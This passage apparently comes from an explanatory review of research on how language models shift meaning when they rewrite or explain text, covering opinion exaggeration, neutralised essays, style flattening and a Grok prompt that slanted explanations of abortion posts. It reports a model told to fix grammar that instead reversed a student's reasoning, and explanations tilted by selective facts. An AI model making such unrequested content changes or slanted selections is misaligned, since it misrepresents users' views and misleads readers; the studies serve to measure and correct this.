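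When a model had helped, readers found the writers more confident, by 7.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also found them less angry, by 3.7 points, but thought they held more extreme opinions, by 4.5 points. This last result resembles the exaggeration that the linear formula leaves out.

Some of the change occurred because the model often had little to work from. Averaged over 20 ratings, the difference between the two paragraphs was 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's level of agreement. It fell to 6.0 when the model improved the writer's full paragraph, and to 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" the paragraph. The last two figures are the relevant ones for a rewriting test, and neither is close to zero.

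Writers edited only 23% of the drafts, mostly lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. They may have been right, because the study compares the model's paragraph with the writer's own, which might understate what the writer believes. But most writers also said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme.

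In a second experiment, warnings about these effects did not make writers edit more often. In a third, an instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The researchers then trained models to score several candidate paragraphs and pick one that distorted less. This reduced the distortion, but writers were less willing to accept the selected paragraphs.

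Developers of detoxification and debiasing tools often recommend leaving the final decision to a person. These findings cast doubt on that safeguard, because people will probably notice an invented fact more often than a slightly stronger version of their own opinion.

### Essays that became more neutral

Rewrites can also change meaning in ways other than exaggeration. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the other 45 wrote alone. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

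About half of the people with access to the model used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the control group. Among heavy users, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms than in the control group. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was with its own.

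Random assignment doesn't cover the comparison with heavy users, because people chose how much to rely on the model. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more likely to let a model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway.

The contrast with the British study probably comes from a difference in the prompts. Röttger's team always gave the model the writer's position or reasons, and the model's text strongly supported them. A person who asks a chatbot an open question about money and happiness may not include a position in the prompt.

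### Edits that were supposed to fix only grammar

The second part of the study by Abdulhai and colleagues is closer to a rewriting test. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft and the student revised it. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts, usually with the same comments. They then measured how much the meaning changed by comparing lists of numbers representing the texts, much as the stance programs did.

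The students' own revisions were small and varied in direction, while the models' revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction. The researchers describe that direction as support for self-driving cars, based on the examples they read.

One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to revise for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which the new reason contradicts. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently, though none of these changes fixed a grammatical error.

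Such cases seem to depend heavily on the expert's comments, and a plain request to correct grammar is much safer than the example implies. When the models received only the draft and the request to revise it for grammar, the average shift in meaning was between 0.010 and 0.013. With the comments, it was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so following them would change the content, which conflicted with the request to revise for grammar.

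The study also reports large changes under "minimal" edits, including 31% to 56% fewer pronouns as impersonal argument replaced personal experience. But the prompt for these edits was to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", with no instruction to limit changes. In the Wikipedia test, where the prompt included such an instruction, GPT-4 made fewer needless edits.

### The same content in a more uniform style

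Some of language models' rewriting habits leave the claims in a text mostly intact but change how it sounds. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as to rephrase the text or to use the best grammar.

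The researchers scored each text's complexity by how varied its vocabulary was and how far apart grammatically linked words stood. They report that the variance of these scores, which measures how much the texts differ in complexity, fell by 21% to 50% after rewriting.

The published results cover 12 combinations of model, request and type of text, and the drop was statistically significant in ten of them. One of those ten drops was only about 18%, so the range should start slightly lower. Llama's grammar edits made the abstracts more varied, though that increase could be due to chance.

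This is the flattening that the linear formula describes, applied to style instead of opinion. If every text moved a fifth of the way toward a common level of complexity (m = 0.8), the variance in complexity would fall to m², or 64% of its original value, and that 36% drop is within the range the researchers found.

The rewrites kept the core content. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, describes the styles as converging "without changing the overall meaning". As evidence, 87% of the rewrites had a similarity score above 0.95 out of 1. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated the similarity at 2.97 out of 3 on average.

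That evidence supports a claim about the gist of a story. In one example, a person tied to a chair struggles against leather straps, and a version written for conciseness keeps the struggle but omits the leather, which most readers would call the same scene. The evidence is weaker for opinions, because reversing one comparison can change the conclusion while leaving nearly all the words the same. A similarity score could easily miss the error in the essay about self-driving cars, just as similarity scores for toxic posts missed the deletion of important words.

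Style can also affect which side a writer seems to be on. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict the party of 710 members of Congress from their speeches. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the speeches, the programs misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often. The programs were trained only on original speeches, so the polished style of the rewrites, rather than their politics, may have caused the errors. The same could be true of the stance scores for Twitter posts. All three models in this study are old, and later ones may imitate a writer's style more closely when asked.

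### An instruction that tilted explanations

These habits also matter when models explain posts rather than rewrite them. X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that has xAI's model Grok give background on a user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from X's published prompt and tested it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion.

Grok answered with three short claims per post. The researchers ran each post five times, which gave 1,170 claims, and had GPT-5.4 classify each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

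For posts in favor of abortion rights, 35% of the claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for posts against abortion. After accounting for repeated runs of the same post, the researchers estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion than one in favor. The 95% interval runs from 9 to 38 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

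The prompt contains four guidelines for a good answer. The researchers removed each one in turn and reran the test. Only one had a significant effect on the imbalance, an instruction for Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" and to remain objective. Adding it to the other three widened the gap in support by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining imbalance was too small to distinguish from chance.

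The guideline doesn't mention abortion or name a side. Someone at X could have written it without thinking about abortion, and someone reading the prompt would have trouble predicting its effect.

A claim can support one side and still be true. The examples that taught GPT-5.4 what counts as supporting abortion include medical findings, such as one about when a fetus can feel pain. Grok's explanations could therefore have been slanted by their selection of facts, even if every statement in them was accurate. A reader who checked each claim separately would not detect this kind of framing.

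The same risk applies to a tool that explains why a passage is biased. If its instructions make it more likely to find support for one side, it may flag loaded wording only when it comes from the other side. Tests of explanations could check for this with matched passages from opposing sides, as the researchers did with the posts.

The audit covers one topic and only posts from 2016 that were still online. It used xAI's programming interface rather than the button on X, so users may have seen somewhat different answers. X can change the prompt at any time, so the results apply only to the version the researchers copied.
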